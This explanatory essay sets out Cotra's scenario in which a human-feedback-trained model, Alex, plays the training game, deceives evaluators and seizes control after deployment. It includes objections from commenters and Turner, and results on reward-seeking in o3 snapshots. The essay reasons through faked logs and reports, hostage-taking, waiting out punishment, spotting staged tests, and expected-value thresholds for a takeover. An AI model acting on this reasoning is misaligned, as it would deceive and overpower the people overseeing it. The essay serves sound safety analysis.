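# Cotra's argument that a deployed AI trained on human feedback would take over

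## The story of Alex and how humans lose control after deployment

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published an essay titled *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to set off an explosion in science and technology and bring the world into a qualitatively different future. A takeover is a coup or uprising by AI systems, possibly violent, after which humans cannot regain control, though it need not kill everyone. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if AI companies keep scaling up roughly the training methods they already use and guard only against the everyday ways a model can misbehave.

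Cotra makes her argument through a story about a fictional company, Magma, and the model it trains, Alex. She retold the story that November in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on how Artificial Intelligence Could Cause Catastrophe* (2022). She has since moved to METR, which measures what AI systems can do, as Cotra (2026) mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

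### Alex in the lab

Magma wants its model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist or engineer does at a computer. For simplicity, Cotra assumes that Alex takes in an image of a screen and puts out keystrokes. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) for that stretch of activity (an episode), and is adjusted so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. The tasks range from olympiad mathematics and StarCraft to writing software and giving business advice. Some scores come directly from a game or a compiler, but human judgments are central, so Cotra calls the method human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Its ingredients were already familiar in 2022, and she chose it because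 it was the most straightforward route to transformative AI that she could imagine working.

Cotra argues that training would give Alex what she calls situational awareness, meaning that it would understand that it is a model in training and how its trainers judge it. She doesn't think this would take brilliant insight, because Magma's staff would tell Alex what it is, partly so that it does not pass itself off as human to customers. They would also have it work on machine learning research, which requires knowing how such training works. She compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after hours affects who makes partner.

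Evaluators reward what looks good to them, and they sometimes make mistakes. When they hold a false belief, they give more reward to an answer that agrees with it than to the truth. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s and asks it how the solar system works, and Alex gets more reward for saying that the Sun orbits the Earth. She gives another example in her Future of Life Institute interview. Reviewers can easily see whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder for them to see whether it will be maintainable, so training favors effort on the tests. Many such cases push Alex toward what Cotra calls playing the training game. It acts so as to look as good as possible to the people giving reward, and it knowingly goes against their intent when doing so gets more reward.

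Magma can respond by hiring more thoughtful evaluators, penalizing the lies it catches, and staging temptations to see whether Alex gives in. Cotra expects these measures to improve Alex's behavior but not to stop it from playing the training game. Alex could still gain reward by exploiting the mistakes that thoughtful evaluators make and by working out which temptations are staged. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never encountered a situation in training where it could tell that deceit would earn more.

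When Cotra writes that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means that doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. Higher reward alone doesn't establish that training would produce this behavior, though she believes it would.

While Alex stays in the lab, the harm is modest. Alex sometimes slants an answer or neglects work that nobody checks. Employees, consultants and politicians do the same, and Cotra does not consider this alone an imminent danger.

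### The three assumptions

Three assumptions carry the story from the lab to the outside world.

- **Racing forward.** AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity combined if they were so inclined.
- **HFDT scales far.** Larger models and harder tasks, with no change in the basic training strategy, eventually yield models that can advance frontier science on their own and then go on improving.
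- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work seriously on day-to-day safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra thinks the second assumption is plausible enough to examine, but she doesn't defend it in the essay. She adopts the first and third without believing them. In her experience, conversations about takeover drift toward how people would react to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such dangerous systems at all. Fixing both answers in advance lets her ask what the training method would lead to if nobody did anything special. A month later, her colleague Holden Karnofsky published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), which starts from her argument and surveys strategies that might prevent the outcome.

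Under the naive safety effort, Magma still wants a model that does not insult customers, promote self-harm or accidentally delete a codebase, and Cotra expects ordinary methods to deliver one. Eventually Magma's researchers cannot devise a test on which Alex behaves badly. A company that cared a great deal about safety in general, but had never worried about a coup, would see those results and feel that releasing Alex was responsible. Cotra also suspects that competitive pressure may make the racing assumption true, in which case the least cautious companies would make the third assumption true as well.

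### Deployment and the feedback loop

Once Alex passes the tests, Magma deploys it. Hundreds of thousands or millions of copies get access to the internet; in the interview, Cotra puts the number as high as tens of millions. Copies whose work requires it can also trade, hire people or operate machinery remotely. Magma has them do research that matters to its business, such as developing better computer chips, robots and AI training software.

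Much of that research helps Magma run more and better copies of Alex. More efficient chips let it run more copies on the same hardware budget, and it spends profits from drugs, logistics or trading on more hardware. Research on AI itself yields copies that do more with less computing power. This larger and more capable workforce then does the next round of research.

An ordinary company's profits also pay for more research, but new human scientists take decades to raise and train. Magma can copy a trained researcher almost instantly and install an improvement in every copy at once. If a new chip design lets the same budget run 10% more copies, Magma has 10% more researchers working on the next design. Cotra describes the result as a populous "virtual civilization" inside Magma's datacenter that soon surpasses human civilization in science and technology.

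Cotra compares Magma's own researchers, who watch this from outside, to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened between 1700 and 2022. The viewer could see that a lot was changing, and perhaps that people seemed richer, but would have little hope of judging whether a particular decision was good.

Training continues after deployment, which in the story is the moment when Alex begins to affect the outside world. Magma keeps adjusting the model according to how well the copies do their work, and it has good commercial reasons to do so, since it wants Alex to be good at real research. The training signals can include the efficiency of the chips that the copies design, the results of experiments that test their hypotheses, and how much money they make per day. Reward therefore still shapes Alex's behavior after humans can no longer judge most of what they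 are rewarding.

In the lab, an evaluator could look at one action and score it. After deployment, copies of Alex make too many decisions, too quickly, for humans to score each one, and the decisions often rest on knowledge that no human shares. In the interview, Cotra gives the example of a copy that has a feeling, based on long experience, about how many toothbrushes to stock in a warehouse in Indiana. Managers can't tell whether the feeling is right, but they can tell whether the company made money that quarter, so they reward that. Human feedback shifts from single decisions to whole products, and then to broad signs such as rising profits or people seeming better off. Nobody examines what happens between the instruction and the quarterly result. Eventually, humans may have little besides the financial reports to go on, and by then copies of Alex could be falsifying them.

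### How fast and how many

The loss of oversight depends heavily on two quantities: how fast each copy thinks and how many copies there are.

Cotra gives a rough calculation of speed in a footnote. The A100, the leading AI chip as of March 2021, performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. The researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain is about 10¹⁵ per second, or about 7 times as many. Cotra rounds this to 10 chips per brain.

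Memory is much scarcer on these chips. If each synapse, or connection between nerve cells, counts as one byte, the brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes. An A100 holds about 8 × 10¹⁰. Matching the brain's storage therefore takes about 1,250 chips, or roughly 1,000. A model whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) held as much information as a brain would need all 1,000 chips just to fit. But 10 chips already supply a brain's worth of arithmetic, so 1,000 supply about 100 times as much:

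1,000 chips ÷ 10 chips per brain ≈ 100

Such a system could use each parameter about 100 times as often as the brain uses each synapse. If that turned entirely into faster thinking, a copy could do a year's worth of human thinking in under four days.

Both brain figures are very uncertain, and the calculation counts only arithmetic. Real chips also spend time fetching parameters from memory, which can keep a single copy well below its theoretical speed. Engineers often use the spare arithmetic capacity to run many copies at once. The factor of 100 is better read as how much more thinking a brain-sized set of chips could do, through a mix of faster copies and more copies.

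The number of copies a company can run depends on how much computing power it used for training. Cotra gives no figures, but she points out that training a model generally means running it for a huge number of subjective years (years of experience at a human pace). The company must own or rent enough chips to do this, and once training ends, it can use them to run copies of the model.

Suppose Alex's training took one million subjective years and Magma completed it in six months. Suppose also that a year of training costs three times as much computation as a year of simply running the model, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust each parameter. Then:

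- The training used as much computation as 3 million years of running Alex.
- The chips delivered that in half a year, a rate of 6 million years of running per calendar year.
- On the day the lab training ends, the same chips could run 6 million copies at human pace, or 60,000 copies at 100 times human pace.

In this example, Magma could go from having no copies of Alex at work to having a research staff of millions without buying new chips. The number would be somewhat lower because Magma would need some of its chips to continue training. Needing more computation to train Alex would give little protection, because training it in the same time would take more chips, which Magma could then use to run more copies.

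### The danger of generalizing well

Researchers call this change a distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a model takes important actions differ systematically from those in which it first trained. Cotra's simple example is an image recognition model that learned from clear, well-lit pictures and must then interpret dark or blurry ones. The shift is far larger for Alex. During its initial training, its actions stayed on Magma's servers and humans understood most of what it did, but now it acts on the whole world and the people observing it understand less each week. Continued training does not correct for the shift, because the reward signals have changed too.

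Cotra worries that Alex will generalize well after deployment, whereas the usual worry about distribution shift is that a model will generalize badly, as when the image model mistakes a dim photograph of a dog for a cat. In the lab, Alex became good at finding whatever strategy earned the most reward in unfamiliar circumstances. If it keeps that skill in deployment, it will find that the best strategy is now to take control of its own rewards, which it could set as high as possible. A takeover attempt would then be successful generalization, in the technical sense. Larger models trained on broader data usually generalize better, which helps with problems such as offensive speech, because the model more quickly learns what its trainers want and applies it in new settings. Cotra expects the same trend to increase the risk of takeover.

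### What the story simplifies

Cotra considers the exact story very unlikely. In the story, Magma trains one general-purpose scientist from scratch, the lab phase and deployment are clearly separate, and takeoff is sudden, with research moving at its ordinary pace until Alex arrives and then packing decades of innovation into months. In 2022, she mainly expected a slower, messier process in which many specialized models divided the work and training continued for years, with no clear boundary between releasing one model and training the next. She also simplifies the story by setting aside the chance that Alex escapes during the lab phase, which makes it safer than she thinks reality would be.

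The assumption that progress would continue at an ordinary pace before deployment now looks the most outdated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites a METR finding that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed over a year, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra's earlier essay had allowed for such a gradual speedup, but she was not convinced that it would make the situation much safer.

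Cotra argued that her conclusions carry over to the messier world, with one important possible exception. If many models almost as capable as Alex already exist when Alex appears, Magma might use them to supervise it, and they might do so better than humans could. She thought it was far from straightforward to turn that idea into a reliable way of stopping the training game, and she did not know how much time there would be to try.

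## Why Cotra thinks Alex would seize control whatever its motives

Many different motives could lead Alex to behave in the ways that training rewards, so Cotra considers two cases in *Without specific countermeasures*: Alex still seeks reward after Magma deploys it, or it wants something else. She expects a takeover attempt in both cases. In a comment on the copy posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum, she told a reader that she was agnostic about which case was right.

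### If Alex seeks reward

Magma cannot always give Alex the highest possible reward, because training would then no longer push Alex to do better work. Human evaluators also sometimes give less than the maximum by mistake. If Alex controlled its own reward, it could always give itself the maximum.

At first this hardly matters, because an attempt to take control would fail. But after deployment the copies of Alex become more numerous and capable, so an attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Cotra argues that at some point an attempt has a higher expected reward than continuing to do what humans want, where expected reward is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

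What Alex would have to seize depends on what it treats as its reward after deployment. Cotra admits that this is not entirely clear, and she considers three possibilities.

Alex might care about the reward recorded for an episode in one of Magma's datacenters. Once it was powerful enough, it could take the datacenter by force and change the recorded reward. It would then have to defend the datacenter, because humans would want to take it back and record a very negative reward.

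Alex might instead care about certain people entering high scores. Editing the file would not satisfy it, but it could take those people hostage and force them to do so. It would then have to fight off anyone who tried to rescue them.

Alex might instead care about people believing, over the long run, that it is doing a good job. It could then control everything they see of its work. When Magma's staff asked for bug reports or logs of what the copies had done, Alex could show them impressive records it had made up. Cotra finds this easier to imagine because Alex would by then have written almost all of the datacenter's code and designed almost all of its hardware. Depending on what Alex counted as a belief, it could also change people's minds directly, with drugs, brain surgery or cult methods, or kill the people who were hardest to fool.

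Cotra expects that a powerful enough Alex would eventually achieve most of these aims better by seizing control of whatever physical process determines its reward than by continuing to please its evaluators.

### When an attempt pays

Cotra makes this comparison in words. A simple formula illustrates it, though neither the formula nor the numbers below are hers. Let C be the reward Alex expects if it keeps cooperating, T its reward after a successful takeover, and F its reward after a failed one. If the chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average:

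p × T + (1 − p) × F

This is more than C when:

p > (C − F) / (T − F)

Suppose cooperating is worth 0.8 to Alex, successfully seizing control is worth the maximum of 1, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Attempting to seize control then has a higher expected value than cooperating if the chance of success is above 80%. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Case | C | T | F | Chance of success needed |
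|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure earns nothing | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Magma punishes failure heavily | 0.8 | 1 | −10 | about 98% |
| Success earns far more | 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0.8% |

A penalty makes Alex more cautious, but as long as T is larger than C, no penalty raises the threshold to 100%. Even with F at −1,000, Alex would make the attempt once it was more than 99.98% sure of success. Heavy penalties would therefore protect Magma well if Alex could never become that sure. In Cotra's story, Alex eventually can become that sure, because nobody stops its power from growing.

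The last row shows how much the threshold depends on the future reward Alex counts. T could be 100 if Alex counts 100 episodes at the maximum reward after a takeover but expects only one more episode if it cooperates, perhaps because Magma is about to replace it. Alex would then attempt a takeover even with a one in a hundred chance of success. If Alex instead expected Magma to keep running it for the same 100 episodes, cooperating would earn 80 and the threshold would return to 80%, so caring about the future is not enough to make the threshold low. It is very low only if control brings much more reward than cooperation, for instance because Alex runs for longer or can record larger numbers.

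An Alex that cared only about the current episode would have much less reason to seize control, because it would gain only if it could do so and raise its reward before the episode ended. Cotra expects Alex to look further ahead, partly because Magma would revise old rewards as later results came in.

### If Alex wants something else

Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would not simply seek reward after deployment. She compares training to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but left them with desires for sex, companionship, money and prestige rather than for fitness itself. Training might likewise leave Alex with a complicated set of motives that are hard to predict from its rewards.

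Cotra compares Magma's position then to trying to keep control of a scientifically advanced alien species. Magma would decide which of the aliens continued to exist and use reward and punishment to change their psychology so that they served humans better. She argues that whatever the aliens wanted, they could probably get more of it if humans did not have absolute power over them. A takeover would give them freedom, security and resources, which are useful for most purposes.

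*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point using the term "instrumental goals", meaning goals an agent pursues only because they help with something else. For instance, someone who wants more blog subscribers may try to write an insightful post. Survival and power help with almost any goal, so Bengio and colleagues expect sufficiently intelligent goal-seeking AI systems to pursue them.

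This part of the argument still assumes that Alex wants some outcome that more power would help bring about, and wants it enough to accept the risk of failure. A model that cared only about finishing the task in front of it, or about following a certain procedure, might have little use for more power.

### Benevolence and moral rules

The main way Cotra can see this ending well for Magma is if Alex wants to help and empower humans. She agrees that training could produce this goal, but a straightforwardly benevolent Alex would sometimes have earned less reward by telling its evaluators unwelcome truths. Training would have pushed it to drop the goal, or at least act on it less openly. If the goal survived to the end of training, Alex had probably learned to lie and manipulate whenever that earned more reward, as it would have with any other goal.

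Magma therefore could not tell from Alex's behavior in the lab which goal it had. An Alex that wanted to discover all the secrets of the universe would also have tried to earn high reward, because that would make Magma more likely to build other models like it.

Cotra thinks a goal of helping people is more likely than a random one, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Early in training, before Alex understood its situation well, an urge to help would have earned reward, but so would an urge to understand some part of the world, an urge to finish tasks quickly, and many stranger urges that humans would not recognize. Which of these became Alex's long-term goals would depend on the built-in tendencies of neural networks and of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts them during training. Cotra considers it unlikely that those tendencies happen to favor humans. This judgment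 about how training works does not follow from her point about identical behavior.

Cotra would put more trust in a prediction that a powerful model will pass up reward to be honest if researchers could make similar predictions correctly many times in different domains. For example, they might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead because that is more natural for gradient descent.

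Some people hope that moral lessons from early training would last. Most adults learned not to steal as children, when they were easy to catch, and they still don't steal when they could get away with it. Alex might similarly learn to dislike clever tricks while it was still bad at them. Cotra replies that Alex could just as well pick up other attitudes that went along with early success, such as curiosity. She also doubts that a dislike of tricks would survive if deception kept earning significantly more reward. And before reinforcement learning began, Alex would already have read a great deal, possibly including many papers about how such training works, so it would not be as impressionable as a child.

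Cotra also doubts a related hope, that Alex would follow moral rules in pursuing ambitious goals, as most people do. Few humans are psychopaths, so perhaps few models would be willing to do great harm. Cotra thinks this comparison leaves out Alex's position. Its copies live under the near-absolute control of a group that does not share their values or have their interests at heart, and she thinks humans in that position could rebel without being psychopaths.

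Cotra allows that Alex might follow some rules, for example by trying to limit harm to bystanders during a takeover. But she thinks leaving humans fully in control would require much more extreme obedience, which she compares to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors. The comparison is persuasive only if Alex, like a captive, has interests that human control frustrates. It would fail if training produced a model that had no such interests or that cared about human oversight for its own sake.

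### Why punishment selects for patience

Alex might misjudge its chances and try to seize control too early. Magma might then catch it planning violence or getting around the company's security. Under the naive safety effort, Magma would respond as it does to other bad behavior, by penalizing Alex and staging situations that tempt it to misbehave. It would also search Alex's past actions for similar attempts and penalize those.

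Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the bad behavior that Magma can detect, but she worries about what Alex would learn from it. Magma can punish an attempt to seize power only if it is still in control afterward. An Alex that has learned never to seize power may behave the same in every test as an Alex that has learned not to try while humans can still punish it. The second Alex would earn more reward if a real opportunity came, because a coup fast enough to stop Magma from changing the rewards would never be penalized.

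Cotra thinks artificial temptations would help somewhat, because Alex would pass up some real opportunities that it could not be sure were real. But Alex could look for evidence that would be too expensive for humans to fake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested the example of someone factoring an extremely large number. This would cost too much to do just for a test, but somebody would probably do it eventually. Alex might also find a security flaw that it could recognize only because it knew something about computer hardware that no human knew. It could then be fairly confident that the flaw was not a trap.

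Cotra lists a stronger version of this training among the measures that go beyond the naive safety effort. Magma could reward one model for finding inputs that fool another into believing a takeover is possible, and then select against models that try to take over in response.

Patience also pays for a simpler reason, which the earlier formula leaves out because it considers only a single attempt. Suppose that Alex counts 100 future episodes and earns 0.8 in each while it cooperates, 1 in each after a takeover, and nothing after a failure. If it tries today with an 80% chance of success, it can expect a total of 80, the same as if it cooperated throughout. If it cooperates for ten more episodes and its chance rises to 95%, it can expect more:

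10 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 90 × 1 = 93.5

A commenter on *Without specific countermeasures* made this argument without the numbers. The commenter thought a premature attempt very unlikely, because waiting would mean a few months or years of slightly lower reward for Alex, while failing could mean losing everything. If that is right, Magma might never get the warning of a failed attempt. It would see less and less bad behavior in its tests, just as it would if the training had made Alex safe.

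Magma could respond to a warning by shutting Alex down permanently. Cotra thinks competition would give Magma a strong reason not to, because unless it had a long lead, another company would probably soon deploy a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one.

### Why Alex would not stop at the reward channel

Alex might be able to tamper with its reward long before it could take over. It could edit the logs of its actions before evaluators read them, change the evaluators' software so that a "thumbs down" counted as a "thumbs up", or bribe an employee. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would try such things in the lab, since anyone who found out could go back and record a large negative reward.

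One LessWrong reader asked why Alex would seize control of humanity. Seizing only the datacenters, or Magma itself, seemed much easier to the reader, who saw no additional reward in going further.

Cotra answers that humans could take the reward channel back. They could retake the datacenter or destroy it. In a reply to another commenter, she wrote that once AI systems decide to escape human control, they are "functionally at war with humanity".

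The longer Alex wants to keep its reward high, the more of the world it would need to control. It might be able to hold a datacenter for an hour with only a locked door and some forged messages, but to hold it for decades it would need electricity, spare parts and protection from armies.

Three years later, Bengio and colleagues restate this argument with an analogy. A trainer teaches a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. When the cub grows into a grizzly, it realizes it can just take the fish, and it no longer has a reason to do the tricks. An AI system that understood its own training could likewise see that each past success had ended with a high number in a certain memory location, and that it could write the number there itself. Humans might notice and switch it off, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. To keep its computers running after that, it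 might have to control much of the economy.

Bengio and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Under what Bengio and colleagues call mild assumptions, the policy that earns the most expected reward in the long run is to tamper with the reward mechanism. The result does not establish that training would produce a model that finds this policy and follows it. Bengio and colleagues say only that this is plausible for a system with enough intelligence and enough opportunity to act.

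### Whether humans would survive

A takeover would not have to kill everyone. If Alex wanted certain people to enter high scores or to believe it was doing well, it would need some of them alive. But Cotra mentions eliminating humans as one way Alex might defend its control.

When a commenter asked why a godlike AI would bother to take over from humans, who would be as weak as ants by comparison, Cotra replied that she was not at all confident that it would kill everyone for their atoms, since it would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. She expected violence earlier, while the AI systems were still securing their position, but perhaps no more than there was when technologically advanced groups of humans colonized less advanced ones.

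Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that the survivors might build a second powerful AI that could threaten the first. He thought it would be complicated to prevent this while letting people live as they liked, whereas killing them all could take less than a day. Cotra answered that an AI with far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth would not need to worry about what humans built there. Pace was less sure, and later added that the threat did not have to be large for his argument to work, as long as dealing with it took notably more effort than killing everyone.

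Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with introducing her to many of the essay's main arguments, thought the ruling AI systems could easily contain humans. They could assign many small, superintelligent police drones to each person and build controls into every computer. People could otherwise live in great wealth, which would take a tiny part of the solar system's resources. Pace doubted this arrangement would hold for the 10³⁶ years he thought life might last in the universe. If the arrangement kept humans alive only until the Sun died, in about 5 billion years, he considered the loss of value essentially the same as extinction.

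## Objections about Alex's motives, and the evidence from real models

### Turner's objection

Cotra's argument is simplest if Alex still seeks reward after deployment. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning gives little reason to expect this. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and those are rarely about reward. When someone enjoys a slice of pizza, the brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens "this pizza will be rewarding" only if the person was already thinking that.

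Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the AI's routines for spotting trash and picking it up. Turner sees no reason for the AI to seize the button, even if it later works out what the button does. Pressing the button itself would only strengthen its habit of pressing the button, and an AI that wants trash put away can foresee that it would then put away less trash.

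An obvious reply is that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution did not produce animals that want genetic fitness, which Cotra also notes. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a model earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors models that seek reward, the goal, or red things.

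Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning method ends up with the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these results assume far more exploration than any real system could do, since an AI that tried every possible action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

Turner put the objection to Cotra in the comments on her essay. Cotra replied that her claim was about behavior. She said that models with many different psychologies could work out what earns the most reward and do it, and that she expected training to filter out models that don't. Turner asked what would do the filtering, since designers would hardly throw away an impressive AI for missing some reward on one step. Cotra answered that she meant gradient descent, not the designers. Turner also maintained that a model would not pursue reward in this way unless it already valued reward for its own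 sake. He gave the example of neuroscientists, who know that stimulating the brain directly produces more reward but don't wire up their own brains.

Cotra's claim about behavior does not require Alex to value reward for its own sake, but training must still teach it the strategy of working out what earns reward. Turner doubts that training usually would. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do make reward the target of optimization. Turner later limited his essay's argument to methods that adjust a model's behavior directly, without having it learn to predict the consequences of its actions.

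Turner also wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed models that first learn from large amounts of text. Alex would be such a model. It would have read about reward long before anyone rewarded it, so it could already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

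Even if Turner is right, Alex might want control for other reasons. In a footnote to Turner's essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Cotra makes a similar argument about an Alex that wants something other than reward.

### A lasting wish to please

A LessWrong commenter called "Not Relevant" thought that Alex might keep some good motives. Early in training, before Alex understood its situation, it would learn many habits that earn reward, such as being polite and not hurting anyone. These habits would still earn reward once Alex understood how its trainers judged it. The commenter saw little pressure to replace them with a desire for reward, except in rare accidents, such as an operator reversing the scores. Alex would learn some wrong lessons, such as when to tell people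 unwelcome truths, but it might learn others correctly.

Cotra answered that the pressure would be constant. In nearly every complicated task, Alex could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than fully forthright, for example by covering up a small flaw in its work. She ranked the drives that Alex might develop by how reliably they lead to reward:

1. A drive toward the final reward, or toward anything that high reward helps bring about, such as a future full of paperclips.
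2. Drives that usually earn reward, which could include wanting to help people.
3. Drives that help only a little, or only in some situations.
4. Drives that reduce reward.

When two drives conflict, the one higher on the list wins. Cotra notes that the top group is large, because an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to earn reward now. She still expects the first transformative models to have messy motives, with honesty playing a smaller part than reward-seeking and other unintended goals.

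Not Relevant found the point about constant pressure "pretty convincing" but asked whether training would replace all of Alex's motives or just add reward-seeking to them. Some research suggested that a model that already performs well may not switch to a better rule. Cotra ranks drives by how much reward they earn, but that ranking predicts Alex's motives only if training keeps correcting small differences.

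Cotra described an experiment in which researchers would train a model to pursue red things and then reward it for pursuing blue ones. She would be more hopeful if the model kept pursuing red things, because that would show that some early motives can survive later training against them. A motive to be honest might survive in the same way.

### An Alex that cares only about the near term

Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought Alex would probably be more short-sighted than the people running Magma. Models are easier to train on results that arrive quickly, and a company in a race would prefer quick training. A short-sighted Alex would have little reason to pursue a plan whose benefits would come months later.

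Cotra replied that Magma could have both quick training and long-term feedback. Magma could immediately give Alex a reward based on its best guess, then correct that reward as the company learned more and train on the corrected version. She considers this natural for a company to do, because it makes the model better at long-range planning and helps it pass safety tests.

Suppose Alex spends an hour designing a chip, and Magma revises the reward six months later, after testing the chip. These numbers are illustrative.

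| What Alex does | Reward at first | Reward after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a flaw in the design | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fixes the flaw and finishes late | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tries to seize the datacenter and edit the record | 0 | 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails |

If Magma trains only on the first number, Alex learns to hide the flaw. Training on the revised number teaches Alex to fix the flaw, which is what Magma wants. But an Alex that cares about the revised number also has a reason to accept a low reward now in return for control over the record later. In this example, trying to seize the datacenter becomes worthwhile for Alex once the chance of success is above 90%.

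Carl Shulman added that an Alex trained this way might want to raise all its past rewards to the maximum. It might also worry that other AI systems would take over without its help and punish it by lowering its past rewards. Even a model doing short tasks would then have a reason to care who later controls the record of its rewards.

McCluskey accepted that this might make Alex care about results months away, and thought that was "somewhat close" to what a major danger would require. How far ahead Alex looks would depend on how late Magma's corrections usually come. Turner's objection applies here too, because a late correction to the chip design might strengthen good chip design habits without making Alex think about the record. Cotra answers that such corrections push a model to care more about later reward or about something that later reward helps bring about.

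Some models might care about a period even shorter than one episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seeking" for reward-seeking and related motives. One such motive is to maximize the return on a single action. Redwood thinks a model with this motive might be less likely to take over than one that maximizes reward over a whole episode, yet just as useful, because the two would normally behave alike. This similarity would also make it hard for a company to tell from ordinary work which one it had.

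### Habits or goals

A commenter on the EA Forum, where Cotra also posted the essay, questioned her argument that Alex would want control even if it did not seek reward. The commenter thought the argument assumed that Alex would act as if it were maximizing a fairly simple goal. Almost any behavior can be described as maximizing some goal, but that goal is usually very odd, such as "take exactly this action in exactly these circumstances", and a system with a goal like that has no particular use for power.

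The commenter could see training producing the dangerous kind of model only if training worked roughly by picking a simple goal and then finding ways to achieve it, which seemed unlikely for such a messy process. The commenter admitted that this was a weak argument against Cotra's assumption, but thought such a strong assumption needed more support.

Cotra assumes only that enough of Alex's many motives concern the future that human control would interfere with them, not that Alex has one simple goal. She has some reason to expect such motives, since Magma deliberately trains Alex to make creative plans for open-ended, long-term goals. But a model can be good at planning for goals that people give it without having long-term goals of its own. Cotra says she could change her mind if there were stronger arguments that Alex would carry habits rather than goals from training into deployment.

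### Giving Alex what it wants

If an AI has unwanted goals, some may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, applies this idea to Alex's story. In Cotra's version, Magma keeps punishing Alex for misbehavior and so selects for a more patient Alex. In Redwood's, Magma finds out what Alex wants and reliably provides it, unless Magma catches Alex undermining its control.

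The proposal compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to provide other ways. In the retelling, Alex wants Magma to calculate a training update using a reward of 1, and does not care whether Magma ever uses the updated model. Magma can calculate such an update after every task, with a small bonus for good work.

To set the payment, developers would have the AI choose, on real tasks, between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble would give it a 99% chance of getting whatever it wanted most among the things developers could easily provide, and otherwise some neutral outcome. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. In the earlier formula, cooperation is then worth 0.99, a successful takeover 1, and a failed one 0. Alex would need more than a 99% chance of success to prefer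 a takeover, compared with 80% when cooperation was worth 0.8.

The threshold falls if Alex doubts that Magma will keep giving it this much. If Alex puts the chance at 90%, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99, and the threshold drops to about 89%. The calculation also assumes that a successful takeover would give Alex little more than Magma already does. If success were worth 100, as in one of the earlier cases, raising the value of cooperation from 0.8 to 0.99 would raise the threshold only from 0.8% to 0.99%.

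Redwood Research does not present the proposal as a permanent solution, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain that a takeover would succeed. An AI might also have hidden ambitious goals, and satisfying its other wants could then make things worse. If 90% of its motivation came from easily satisfied wants and 10% from a desire for power, satisfying those wants would leave the desire for power guiding most of its behavior, though it could still lose what it was being given if it were caught. A satisfied AI might also work less hard.

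Finding out what an AI wants could be harder still. When the proposal's author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation. Redwood mainly hopes to use the method to get more careful safety research from early AI systems that mostly want to help but care too much about their scores.

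### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's models

Researchers can now test part of the disagreement between Cotra and Turner. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then received a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

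The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later snapshot usually gave up the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. The snapshots increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while choices between other authorities changed much less.

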